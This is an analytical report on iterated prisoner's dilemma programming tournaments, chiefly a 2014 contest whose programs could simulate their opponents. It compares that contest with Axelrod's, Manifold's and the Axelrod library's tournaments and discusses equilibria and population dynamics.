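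**DMRB**, short for DavidMonRoBot, began by testing whether its opponent simulated other programs. It ran the opponent, under a time limit, against a program that never returns a move. If the opponent returned a move anyway, it was probably not simulating, so DMRB treated it as a simple program, looked a few rounds ahead and chose the most profitable move. If the opponent did not return a move, DMRB played ordinary tit-for-tat. DMRB spent only a few hundred milliseconds on its own simulations so that opponents could run it without exceeding their time limits.

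**VOFB**, or VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, was closer to the look-ahead program. It defected if either player had ever defected. Otherwise it ran its opponent to see what the opponent would do next round if VOFB cooperated now, and what it would do if VOFB defected now. VOFB defected if the opponent would not punish a defection or if the run didn't finish. In round 100 it made further runs to see whether the opponent defected against programs that betray a cooperator. If the opponent didn't, VOFB defected.

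**CheeseBot** had a list of simulation-based strategies and used the first one that fitted the situation. Its author mainly wanted it to score as many points as possible against as many opponents as possible. **TatForTit** also used a complicated set of simulations, and often defected shortly before the end of a match.

Of the other four, SwitchBot used a modified tit-for-tat. TwoFacedTit tested whether its opponent took more than ten milliseconds to respond to a program that simulates. If so, it cooperated; otherwise it played tit-for-tat with a defection in the last round. Pip, which was almost 500 lines long, sorted opponents into many types and searched a tree of possible moves. SimpleTFTseer punished any defection severely and ran its opponent in round 100, starting from the first round of the match.

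Programs of this kind can misjudge each other. When SimpleTFTseer met DMRB, it simulated DMRB's move in round 100 to check whether it would defect. In that simulated round, DMRB tested SimpleTFTseer, which had no later round to check and so moved without simulating. DMRB classified it as a simple program and defected, since no retaliation was possible after round 100. SimpleTFTseer therefore defected in round 1 of the actual match, and both programs kept defecting. DMRB's author later calculated that each program had lost about 200 points as a result. Both programs always cooperated with their own copies.

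### Five ways the runs ended

CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat and SwitchBot survived the first stage in every run. AnderBot, DefectBot, Pip and SimpleTFTseer never did. The remaining three competed for the last two places, and the 1,000 runs followed only five patterns:

| Runs | Other survivors of the first stage | Survivors of the second stage | Finished first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 963 | TwoFacedTit, VOFB | CheeseBot, DMRB, VOFB | All three, tied |
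| 32 | TatForTit, TwoFacedTit | CheeseBot, DMRB, TatForTit | TatForTit |
| 3 | TatForTit, TwoFacedTit, VOFB | CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat, TwoFacedTit | CheeseBot and DMRB, tied |
| 1 | TatForTit, VOFB | CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat | CheeseBot and DMRB, tied |
| 1 | TwoFacedTit, VOFB | CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat | CheeseBot and DMRB, tied |

CheeseBot and DMRB therefore shared first place, with 968 runs each. VOFB came third with 963 and TatForTit fourth with 32.

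Usually, the last three programs cooperated with one another throughout and got 600 points each. The first stage had removed most of the programs that defected early or failed to retaliate. Before the contest, tetronian2 had tested an elimination format on the sample programs and found that conditional cooperators usually tied for first.

First and third place were only five runs apart. In three of these runs, VOFB tied with TatForTit for the last spot in the second stage, so both went through. They then defected against each other for almost the whole match, and both dropped out. The other two runs depended on unusual defections. In one, TwoFacedTit defected against VOFB in round 50, apparently for no reason, and in the other, VOFB did the same to TwoFacedTit in round 43. The results therefore don't show that CheeseBot and DMRB were better programs than VOFB.

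The top three programs all cooperated when simulation showed that a defection would bring punishment, and the organiser saw signs of an equilibrium in this similarity. The similarity explains why they did well together, but it doesn't rule out that another program could have scored more against one of them.

### Matches between copies

The contest itself provided no information about how a program treats its copy, so a reader asked for a separate test. The organiser ran some matches of each program against itself:

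- CheeseBot, DMRB, SimHatingTitForTat, SimpleTFTseer, SwitchBot, TatForTit, TwoFacedTit and VOFB always cooperated.
- AnderBot cooperated until one copy defected at random, after which both defected for the rest of the match.
- Pip always defected.
- DefectBot could do nothing else.

The rules gave no direct reward for cooperating with a copy, but one entrant had used this as a core test case and suspected that others had too. The test makes sense because a program that can't cooperate with its own copy may also fail against similar programs by other designers. Of the eight programs that cooperated with their copies, six usually reached the second stage, but SimpleTFTseer never did. None of the other three entries ever reached it either.

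### Which entries were equilibria against themselves?

Another program could almost certainly score more than 300 against DMRB, one of these self-cooperators. DMRB plays plain tit-for-tat against a program that simulates, so it cannot retaliate against a defection in the last round. The other program can cooperate for 99 rounds, run a simulation in round 100 and then defect. DMRB's test detects the simulation, so DMRB cooperates. The opponent gets 302 and DMRB gets 297.

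The simulation matters even if the opponent ignores the result, because without it DMRB would class the opponent as a simple program and defect in round 100 too, leaving the opponent with 298. DMRB's author had considered always defecting in the last round, but worried that opponents would foresee this and defect earlier. That concern was sensible in this field, but it doesn't remove the weakness.

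SimHatingTitForTat fails the same test. In the contest, DMRB cooperated with it for 99 rounds and defected in the last, winning 302–297. SimHatingTitForTat punishes only past defections, so it can't punish one in the last round. TwoFacedTit cooperates with opponents that take more than ten milliseconds, so a slow program can exploit it by cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting.

VOFB is more likely to be an equilibrium. Its first rule deters most early defections, and its check of the next round can reveal a defection planned for round 100 in time to respond in round 99. Whether it is an equilibrium depends on how it treats an opponent that will defect in round 100 whatever VOFB does in round 99. If VOFB counts this as a failure to punish, it defects in round 99 and the opponent gets 294 + 0 + 1 = 295. If VOFB only checks that the opponent would defect after a defection, the opponent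 passes and could get 302.

VOFB's author checked the results and found that only programs with random moves had exploited it. This favours the first interpretation, but ten opponents can't cover every possible reply. The author thought VOFB might be an equilibrium against itself but remained unsure about some details.

CheeseBot's author aimed to ensure that no opponent could push CheeseBot below 300 without also lowering its own score, a property very close to that of a partner. The author found no entry that had pushed CheeseBot below 300 without such a loss. TatForTit came closest by defecting in round 98, after which both programs defected to the end. TatForTit scored 298 and CheeseBot 293. A copy of CheeseBot would have scored 300 in TatForTit's place, so TatForTit's defection was not a better reply.

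The match still leaves some doubt about CheeseBot, because its author expected it to predict the defection and respond one round earlier, in round 97, and didn't know why it hadn't. If it can fail in the same way when a defection is planned for round 100, an opponent could get 302 points. It is even less certain whether TatForTit is a Nash equilibrium against itself, because no match in the contest shows how well another program could do by defecting late against it.

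SimpleTFTseer appears to be an equilibrium against itself, because its severe punishment deters early defections, it starts checking the last round in round 1, and a defection in round 99 only breaks even. DefectBot is certainly one. Two of the entries with the best claim to this property never survived the first stage, while DMRB, which lacks it, shared first place.

VOFB's author nevertheless suggested that the format had been good at picking out equilibrium or near-equilibrium strategies. DMRB is near an equilibrium in Radner's sense, since the best reply to it scores only about 2 points more than DMRB does against its own copy. But as another commenter pointed out, DefectBot is a best reply to itself and still did badly. The format favoured programs that cooperated with many of the others, whether or not they were best replies to themselves.

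### Why TatForTit gave up points

In the 32 runs that TatForTit won, the third stage produced these scores. Each entry is the row program's score against the column program.

| | CheeseBot | DMRB | TatForTit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CheeseBot** | – | 300 | 293 | 593 |
| **DMRB** | 300 | – | 295 | 595 |
| **TatForTit** | 298 | 300 | – | 598 |

If TatForTit had cooperated throughout, all three programs would have tied at 600 points. Instead, it lost 2 points by defecting against CheeseBot in round 98 and broke even by defecting against DMRB in round 99. These defections lost CheeseBot 7 points and DMRB 5. CheeseBot dropped out, and TatForTit then beat DMRB 300–295.

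CheeseBot's author called the first of these defections a bad move in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma but a good one in the tournament. The author said CheeseBot lost 5 points, but that was the margin between the programs' scores. CheeseBot scored 7 points less than it would have under full cooperation.

The look-ahead program would have lost by the same 298–293 score if TatForTit had treated it the same way. The earlier proof still holds, because an opponent that maximizes only its own total would choose 300 over 298. In a contest that eliminates the lower scorers, though, it can be worth giving up those two points to finish ahead of the other program.

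An earlier response would have protected CheeseBot's rank. If it had defected in round 97, as its author intended, and TatForTit had then defected for the rest of the match, CheeseBot would have won 296–291. It would have finished the stage with 596 points, ahead of DMRB's 595 and TatForTit's 591, and TatForTit would have dropped out.

Oesterheld discusses this problem more generally in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Suppose players occasionally have a secret chance to take 100 points from an opponent without gaining or losing any themselves. A player who cares only about their own total has no reason to do this, but one who wants a higher rank does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

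Oesterheld guesses that such incentives matter little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because a program has few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points itself. TatForTit used two, one that lost it no points and one that lost it 2 out of 300. Without them, it would have shared first place in those 32 runs. The guess may still hold for large fields, where a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But an elimination contest is designed to reduce the field to a few programs, and when two remain, one can rise in rank only if the other falls.

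Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the entries into two groups, let each program play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. TatForTit would then gain nothing by lowering CheeseBot's score, since programs would not be ranked against their opponents. The drawback is that the tournament would provide less information about each program. With 40 entries in two equal groups, each program would meet 20 opponents instead of 39. With the eleven entries of 2014, it would meet only five or six, too few to show much about how it plays in general.

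The method has another weakness if the organiser publishes the programs, because anyone could then run them all against one another and publish a combined ranking. A designer who cared about that ranking would have the old incentive again. The Cooperative AI Foundation article considers withholding scores to prevent this, but then readers can't tell a close second place from a distant one.

Ranking programs by first places also favoured TatForTit over steadier entries. TatForTit survived the first stage in only 36 of 1,000 runs, but it won 32 of those and so came fourth. SimHatingTitForTat survived the first stage every time and had the second-highest average score in it, after CheeseBot, but never finished first. It would have done well if programs had been ranked by average points, as in Axelrod's tournaments.

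### Matches against oneself and universal defection

tetronian2's first draft of the rules had each program play a match against itself and admitted only one copy of any identical entries. James Miller objected to both rules. The self-match, Miller argued, favoured cooperation and meant that the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Removing duplicates would work against always-defect, presumably because several people might submit it.

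The first objection is correct about the self-match taken alone. Two copies of a deterministic program always make the same move, so neither can exploit a cooperating opponent. tetronian2 accepted both objections and dropped the self-matches.

Dropping them had the drawback of leaving universal defection as an equilibrium of the whole tournament. A lone look-ahead program among ten copies of always-defect would score 990 points in the first stage, compared with 1,004 for each of the others, and would be eliminated.

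With self-matches, the same program would lead with the 1,290 points calculated earlier, against 1,104 for each of the others. In a field of n entries, the only look-ahead program gets 99n + 201 points and each copy of always-defect gets 100n + 4, so the look-ahead program leads whenever there are fewer than 197 entries. Smaller fields favor it because its match against itself makes up a larger share of its total.

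But self-matches would make a program's score depend directly on how it treats its copy, even if no opponent resembled that copy. Miller's objection still applies, and an organiser has to decide which distortion is worse. The organiser could also leave out self-matches and let designers coordinate. If two of the eleven designers submitted look-ahead programs and the rest submitted always-defect, the two would score 1,191 each and the others 1,008 each.

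In theory, every program in the 2014 tournament could have defected, but Miller was the only person to submit always-defect. VOFB's author had shared Miller's doubts about the format but predicted that many programs would resemble tit-for-tat, and designed VOFB to cooperate with them.

Before the contest, a commenter raised a more basic objection to calling it a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone submits the same deterministic program, everyone ties, whether that program always cooperates or always defects. Mutual cooperation therefore has no advantage over mutual defection in a ranking. tetronian2 had not considered this and doubted that all the players would tie in practice, but agreed that the tournament was "horribly misnamed".

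Miller also proposed the elimination format, arguing that it resembled evolution and markets. In a single round-robin, a program can win by taking points from badly designed opponents. In nature or business, such opponents would not keep getting new resources, so exploiting them would not work for long. This argument persuaded tetronian2, who had initially thought elimination was less fair.

The format removed several weak programs at once, but not all the ones that were easy to exploit. SimHatingTitForTat always reached the second stage, where DMRB could again take an extra 2 points from it in round 100. The comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because successful programs remained single entries instead of becoming more common from one stage to the next.

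### Time limits, mistakes and a small field

An entrant found the fault in the contest's time limits while testing a program called TrollBot. TrollBot ran its opponent against another program, MirrorBot, and then did the opposite of what the opponent had done in that run. If the run took more than ten milliseconds, TrollBot cooperated. MirrorBot runs its opponent and copies its move, so it never finishes against a copy of itself.

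TrollBot did surprisingly well against the sample programs. It beat SmarterMirrorBot, which also simulates under a time limit, 500–0. That match should have ended 300–300, because each program's run of the other should have timed out, leading both to cooperate.

TrollBot ran SmarterMirrorBot for up to ten milliseconds, and within that time SmarterMirrorBot started a run with its own time limit. When either limit expired, the software sent a signal to stop the corresponding run, but the inner timer intercepted both timers' signals. SmarterMirrorBot could therefore treat the expiry of TrollBot's limit as the expiry of its own, default to cooperation and return an answer after it should have been stopped. TrollBot defected in response to that answer.

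Another participant explained the fault and proposed a repair, which tetronian2 planned to test. The repair still left race conditions, meaning the result could depend on which of two processes finished first. An error in the tournament code had also gone unfixed for two weeks, so tetronian2 moved the deadline from 1 to 15 September.

Timing probably explains the strange defection in round 50 of one run. TwoFacedTit made no random choices, so a participant who examined the logs suspected an unusually long or short processing time. VOFB's author suspected that timing had affected VOFB's behaviour too. The final results include moves that the programs' designs don't explain. For a contest planned for 2015, the organiser considered giving each program a fixed number of simulations per round instead of a time limit.

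VOFB's author first submitted SimpleTFTseer and then asked to replace it with VOFB, but the organiser entered both, despite a rule of one program per person. The author reported this after the results came out and thought it had probably made little difference, since SimpleTFTseer did poorly and was not designed to help VOFB.

SimpleTFTseer's entry may also have affected which programs survived the first stage. Six of the eleven entries survived unless there was a tie, but only five would have survived from a field of ten. VOFB was often close to the cut-off, losing its place to TatForTit in 32 runs and tying with it in three others. TwoFacedTit, its other rival for the last two places, missed out only once. Removing SimpleTFTseer would also have removed every program's score against it, so the effect on VOFB is uncertain, but the usual three-way tie might have been quite different.

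With so few entrants, each program's result depended heavily on which others entered. The organiser announced the contest in a less prominent section of the forum, and at least one reader said they would have entered if they had seen it. Several entrants had expected to face the sample programs, which included one that always cooperated and one that moved at random. DMRB's author had written code to exploit simple opponents but found only three in the contest, and estimated that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well.

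Some entries also failed to do what their authors intended. One author noticed after the deadline that the code had two moves in the wrong order, so the program's simulations used the wrong history. TwoFacedTit's author had read one Haskell tutorial before writing it. The results are therefore better evidence about the submitted programs than about the strategies their authors had in mind.

The contest did not test matches of uncertain length. A participant had proposed continuing after each round with probability 99.30925%, which gives a match about an even chance of lasting beyond round 100, but tetronian2 kept the fixed length. After the results came out, a reader offered 20 dollars to the first person to rerun the contest without telling the programs when matches would end. In that version, DMRB could not have timed its defection against SimHatingTitForTat for the final round, and defecting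 earlier would have brought retaliation.

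## Other tournaments, with and without access to the opponent's program

Other tournaments differed from the 2014 tournament in their rules on match length, access to the opponent's program and matches between copies of the same program. Always-defect is an equilibrium against itself under all of their rules, but its ranking depended on the other entrants. It came first in one tournament, 26th of 42 in another and near the bottom in a third.

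The table compares seven designs, two of which are new to this report. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* was a contest on a prediction-market site, where readers could also bet on the entries. The Axelrod library is an open-source collection of more than 200 strategies that researchers use to run large tournaments. The counts exclude programs that organisers added to move at random.

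| Tournament | Rounds in a match | Access to the opponent | Match against own copy | Programs | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's first | 200, known | Past moves | Yes | 14 | Tit-for-tat |
| Axelrod's second | Five preset lengths, unknown to entrants | Past moves | Yes | 62 | Tit-for-tat |
| LessWrong, 2011 | 100, known | Past moves | No | 21 | Tit-for-tat variant that defects in the last two rounds |
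| LessWrong, 2013 | 1 | Source code and simulation | No | 21 | Random moves, mostly defection |
| LessWrong, 2014 | 100, known | Simulation | No | 11 | CheeseBot and DMRB, tied |
| Manifold | Random, from 1 to 100 | Source code and simulation | Yes | 42 | Program that tests whether opponents retaliate |
| Axelrod library | 200, unknown to players | Past moves | No | 176 | Strategy trained by computer |

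### Axelrod's first tournament

For the tournament reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) recruited mainly game theory experts and told them that every match would last 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points per match. The top eight places went to programs that Axelrod classed as "nice", meaning they were not the first to defect. The six other entries came next, just ahead of a program that moved at random.

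Nobody seems to have entered always-defect. Two copies of it would have scored 200 each, but the lowest score any entry got against its own copy was 202, according to the full results that Rapoport and colleagues reprint.

The same results suggest that two of the eight "nice" programs, which came second and sixth, defected in the last two rounds. Each scored 596 against its copy and 600 against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. These scores are what would result if the two programs cooperated for 198 rounds and then defected twice. Full cooperation would also have given them 600 against tit-for-tat, so the defections gained them nothing and lowered tit-for-tat's score by 5. Defecting only in round 200 would have given them 602, but no entry scored that much against tit-for-tat.

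Tit-for-tat's victory depended heavily on one opponent. Tit-for-tat scored 597 points against the program in ninth place, while the runner-up scored only 310 against it. Without that program, the runner-up would have won by 226 points. Axelrod called the ninth- and tenth-placed programs "kingmakers" because they largely decided the order of the top eight.

Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores to work out what would have happened under other formats. In a tournament among only the top eight programs, the two late defectors finished first and second, and tit-for-tat tied for last. They also divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the group winners to a final. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, the late defectors together won about 55% of the finals and tit-for-tat won 11%. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but its opponents there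 were usually cooperative too, and the only way to get ahead of them was to defect late.

### The second tournament and its reruns

Axelrod then circulated the results and invited new entries. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that 62 arrived from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and that tit-for-tat won again. This time the rules gave each match a 0.346% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan a defection for the last round. The continuation probability was therefore about 0.9965, far above the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs to be an equilibrium against itself.

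In practice Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand and used them for every pair of programs. The published account lists only 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds, but the reported average implies that the fifth was 156.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it tries to break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or mostly uncooperative. The original runner-up dropped to 12th. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program could easily have won with different random numbers.

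The field favored both programs. On average, entries cooperated on 75% of their moves, and only those in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would do well when paired with tit-for-tat.

Knight and colleagues also calculated how the tournament would have gone with a few extra entrants, using 209 strategies from the Axelrod library. Tit-for-tat won in 85% of cases with one extra entrant, 61% with three, and 75% with four. In a blog post with the same title, Knight (2025) concludes that the original field suited tit-for-tat unusually well, rather than that tit-for-tat is a strong strategy. Adding four programs to a field of more than 60 hardly changes it. When all 209 entered, Borufsen's program was the best of the originals, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished below it.

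### One round ahead of the field in 2011

A 2011 tournament on LessWrong returned to a known match length of 100 rounds. The payoffs were 7, 4, 1 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so full cooperation earned each player 400 points. The organiser received 25 entries containing 21 distinct strategies and added a program that moved at random.

Four people submitted always-defect, but the rules allowed only one copy. It never lost a match but scored less than the random program. It averaged about 151 points per match, compared with 343 for the variants of tit-for-tat. The six programs that were never the first to defect, including grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, did better than always-defect, but none reached the top five.

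The winner played roughly like tit-for-tat and defected in rounds 99 and 100. This timing worked well against the field because seven of the other entries had their first planned defection in round 100. If one of those entries otherwise plays tit-for-tat, the winner gets 98 × 4 + 7 + 1 = 400 against it, while a copy of that entry would get 99 × 4 + 1 = 397.

Another program, Second Chance, started one round earlier, in round 98, and came third. The scores below are the row program's against the column program.

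| | Defects from round 99 | Defects from round 98 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defects from round 99** | 394 | 390 |
| **Defects from round 98** | 397 | 391 |

Second Chance therefore scores higher than the winner does, both against the winner and against Second Chance. It finished lower because most of the other entrants didn't defect until later. Against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat but defects in round 100, defecting from round 98 on scores 397, 3 points less than defecting from round 99 on.

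The organiser also ran an evolutionary version, in which each program's score determined its number of copies in the next generation. Each of the 22 programs began with 90 copies. Always-defect was extinct by generation 6, and the round-robin winner led after 100 generations.

Second Chance overtook the original winner in a longer run that included 11 more programs from readers of the organiser's blog. By generation 600 only three programs were left. The original winner had 932 copies, another program that defected in the last two rounds had 692, and Second Chance had 374. After 1,000 generations Second Chance had 1,374 copies and the other two had 625 between them. Once the more trusting programs had died out, defecting in round 98 was the better choice against every program that remained.

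This is the chain of ever-earlier defections from the known-length proof, but it could go only as far as the entries allowed. Second Chance scores 391 against a copy of itself, and a program that started defecting in round 97 would have scored 394 against it. Second Chance is therefore not an equilibrium, even though it succeeded in a population that had no such program left.

### Visible source code in a single round

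Alex Mennen's 2013 tournament on LessWrong gave each program its opponent's source code and had every pair play a single round. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperated if the opponent did. Two copies of this entry cooperate, but it isn't an equilibrium against itself, because an opponent can recognise the test and cooperate only there.

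The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36. Accounts differ on why they won. Mennen reported that all three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random, and that the winner favoured defection. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld remembered a winning program that contained particular words other programs looked for, but defected anyway.

Participants who examined the code support Mennen's account. They found that the winner, by Margaret Sy, defected with probability 80%. In the official run it defected in 19 of its 20 matches, compared with an expected 16. Oesterheld's description fits a different entry, by a participant called selbram. That program contained the word "quine" (a program that prints its own text), and at least one opponent cooperated because it found that word. It defected against every opponent and tied for fourth place with 34 points. Selbram had meant it to cooperate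 with opponents that simulated it properly, and had expected far more opponents to do so.

Luck had a large effect on the official result. Three entries always cooperated but scored 24, 26 and 28, because some opponents moved at random. One participant reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores. In these averages, Selbram's program was second with 36.15, Sy's dropped to third with 34.95, and the programs that had officially placed second and third fell to seventh and sixth.

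A program by an entrant named Quinn had the highest average score, 37.08. It cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators to win over programs that tested whether an opponent did so. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected. The delay was meant to make opponents that tried to run it exceed the time limit and score nothing.

Programs that nearly always defected therefore did best. No program could retaliate in a single round, and few recognised a partner worth cooperating with. A program like Tennenholtz's, which cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, would have been a cooperative equilibrium against itself under these rules. But no program played a copy of itself, so Tennenholtz's would have defected in all 20 matches, and nobody could have told from the scores that it could cooperate.

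### Short programs that could run each other

The Manifold tournament allowed JavaScript programs of up to 240 characters. They could read and run their opponents, and each also played a match against itself. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. A match lasted from 1 to 100 games, and the organiser divided each score by the number of games. If all 42 valid programs had always cooperated, each would have finished with 84 points.

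Only the winner, by a user called Multicore, scored higher, with 85. Tit-for-tat came 10th with 66, always-defect came 26th with 57, and a program that always cooperated came last with 42.

Before each move, Multicore's program used simulation to find out three things:

- what the opponent would do in the present game
- what it would do in the next game if Multicore's program defected now
- what it would do in the game after that if Multicore's program defected twice

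If the answers were cooperation, defection and defection, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. This let it cooperate with opponents that would retaliate and exploit those that wouldn't, without losing points by testing them during the match.

To avoid an infinite regress, the program showed the simulated opponent the code of tit-for-tat instead of its own. For the match against itself, it used a simpler rule, cooperating if the opponent's identification number was the same as its own.

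Because of the substitution, the program isn't quite an equilibrium against itself. An opponent could play tit-for-tat whenever it was given tit-for-tat's code, but against Multicore's program cooperate for 99 games and defect in the hundredth. The simulations would show the opponent always cooperating, so the defection would succeed. Few matches last 100 games, so the opponent would gain very little on average. The 2013 sample entry had the same weakness, although Multicore's program can at least punish earlier defections.

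Simulating an opponent could also be risky. One entry tried to shut down the tournament if it detected that another program was simulating it, so that the other program would be disqualified. The trap relied on a small difference between the official simulation function and the function that ran the real games. Multicore's program avoided the trap by building its own copy of the real-game function. Faults and rule violations were common, and only 42 of the 62 submissions were ranked.

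Evan Hubinger designed a similar contest in which programs can simulate one another. Matches last about 100 rounds, but usually not exactly 100, and the lowest scorers drop out until all the survivors tie. One sample program simulates its opponent and plays the move the opponent makes in the simulation, or cooperates if the simulation runs out of time. Two copies of this program would therefore cooperate, even though their simulations of each other would never finish.

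### Teams and secret handshakes

A program that sees only past moves can try to recognise a copy of itself by an unusual opening. One entry in the 2011 tournament, EvilAlliance, began every match with five defections. It then cooperated only if the opponent had also defected five times and had cooperated since. Two copies would have scored 5 + 95 × 4 = 385 each, close to the 400 they would have scored by cooperating throughout.

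In the round-robin, EvilAlliance never met a copy of itself, so it behaved like always-defect and also finished below the random program. In the evolutionary version, only one program in 22 was a copy of EvilAlliance at the start, and it was extinct by generation 6.

It isn't an equilibrium against itself either. An opponent can imitate the opening, cooperate through round 99 and defect in round 100, scoring 5 + 94 × 4 + 7 = 388 points. The handshake shows that an opponent knows the signal, but not what it will do in the last round.

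Handshakes work much better when one designer can enter many programs. A 2004 tournament allowed this and drew 223 entries. A team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some of these were helpers, which defected against outsiders but cooperated with a favoured teammate while it defected against them. The favoured programs took the top three places, and many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

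This success is not evidence of equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, a helper that cooperates for 100 rounds with a defecting teammate scores 0, when it could score 100 by defecting. Its designer accepts this loss because they care about the team's best score rather than the helper's. The favoured program earns its points from helpers, not from cooperating with a copy of itself, and those helpers would not be there if each designer could enter only one program.

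Helpers also appeared in the Manifold tournament, where identification numbers made it easy for programs to recognize each other. One participant reasoned that betting on a strong program and entering others to help it was more profitable than trying to write the winner. Four entries helped Multicore's program, but Multicore had not arranged any of them. Multicore later calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without any helpers.

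### What wins in large modern tournaments

The largest tournaments use the Axelrod library. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes one with 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. The 11 highest scorers were all strategies that researchers had trained by computer to score well against a large set of opponents, and tit-for-tat never won a tournament. Always-defect outscored an average of about 162 of its 175 opponents, more than almost any other strategy, but was not among the 15 highest scorers.

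The best strategies did not defect first against other strong strategies, and they quickly learned to punish weak ones. Some of them are also equilibria against themselves if the length is uncertain. The strategy in tenth place responds only to the previous round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and its other probabilities of cooperating are

p_CD = 0.5217, p_DC = 0 and p_DD = 0.121.

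These numbers satisfy both of Akin's conditions, since 0 is less than 3 × 0.4783 and 0.121 is less than 0.4783. If matches can end, the strategy is an equilibrium against itself when the continuation probability is at least about 0.74. When the researchers trained a deterministic strategy that responds only to the previous round, they got grim trigger, which needs a continuation probability of only 1/2.

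This property was not a training objective. To score well against many opponents, a strategy has to cooperate with those that reciprocate and limit its losses against those that don't, and doing both also makes it hard to exploit.

The library tournament can't test the look-ahead program, because its rules forbid strategies from inspecting their opponents. The rules also exclude strategies that use the match length to defect at the end, the kind the look-ahead program is designed to deter. Strategies that broke the rules could still serve as training opponents.

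Glynatsi and colleagues ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 strategies chosen at random from the library. No strategy did well under all conditions. One of the best predictors of success was how closely a strategy's rate of cooperation matched the tournament average. This is useful to an entrant, but the best rate depends on which other strategies are entered.

### Rankings and equilibrium

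No program can be the best entry against every set of opponents. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) point out in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the best replies to always-defect and to grim trigger already differ in round 1.

To avoid choosing opponents by hand, Mathieu and Delahaye entered all 32 deterministic rules that depend only on each player's previous move. Each pair played 1,000 rounds, and always-defect won by exploiting the many rules that don't respond sensibly to defection. When they let the successful rules multiply, the exploitable rules disappeared and always-defect lost its lead to rules such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat, even though it was an equilibrium against itself in both versions.

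Match scores are more informative than the ranking because they can show that a program is not an equilibrium against itself. In Axelrod's first tournament, for example, the fourth-placed program got 600 against its copy, while the sixth-placed program got 602 against the fourth-placed one. The tenth-placed program got 202 against its copy, while another program got 704 against the tenth-placed one. This comparison requires programs to play their copies, which is a good reason to run self-matches even if they don't count towards the ranking.

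A program can pass this test and still not be an equilibrium. No program in that tournament scored more than 600 against tit-for-tat, although one that defected only in round 200 would have scored 602. The entrants were experts who knew how many rounds there would be, but none submitted such a simple program.

Letting entrants study each other's programs and try again would make such gaps less likely. The rules for a second Manifold tournament allow three rounds of submissions, with all programs made public after each round. New programs also have to play the old ones. Even then, designers would be trying to score well against the whole field, and might ignore a way to gain 2 points from one opponent. A direct test would be to offer a prize to anyone who could score more against a particular program than a copy of that program does.

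## Self-cooperating programs and always-defect in mixed populations

A tournament ranks programs against a fixed field. In a population model, such as the evolutionary version of the 2011 tournament, programs with higher scores become more common, which changes the opponents a program meets later. When both players know that a match has 100 rounds, the look-ahead program and always-defect each form an equilibrium when played against themselves, so this property doesn't determine which does better when both are present.

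### The share at which cooperation pays

Each entry below is the row program's score against the column program over 100 rounds.

| | Look-ahead | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Look-ahead** | 300 | 99 |
| **Always-defect** | 104 | 100 |

Suppose a share x of the population uses the look-ahead program and the rest always defect. If opponents meet at random, the look-ahead program expects 300x + 99(1 − x) = 99 + 201x points, and always-defect expects 104x + 100(1 − x) = 100 + 4x. The look-ahead program does better when x is above 1/197, or about 0.5%. This threshold is low because the look-ahead program scores only 1 point less than always-defect when the opponent is a defector, but 196 points more when the opponent is a look-ahead program.

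In a match of n rounds, the critical share is 1/(2n − 3) when n is at least 4. In a three-round match, the look-ahead program runs its check before its first move, so always-defect can never exploit it.

Tit-for-tat gives the same kind of result when the length is uncertain. It scores 1 point less than always-defect would against a defector, and (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) more against a copy of itself, where δ is the continuation probability. Its critical share is therefore

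x = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| δ | Average rounds | Tit-for-tat against its copy | Always-defect against tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat against always-defect | Always-defect against its copy | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 104 | 99 | 100 | 1/197 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 1/17 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |

At δ = 0.99 all four scores match those in the first table, so whether the players know the length makes no difference when always-defect is the only other strategy. At δ = 2/3, the lowest value at which tit-for-tat is an equilibrium against itself, a third of the population has to play tit-for-tat before it does better than always-defect.

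### Replicator dynamics and basins of attraction

The standard model of such a population is the replicator equation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, give it in the form

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ is its expected score and f̄ is the population's average score. A strategy spreads if it scores above the average and declines if it scores below. The model assumes an infinitely large population and includes no chance events, so the starting shares determine everything that follows.

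For the look-ahead program and always-defect, the equation becomes

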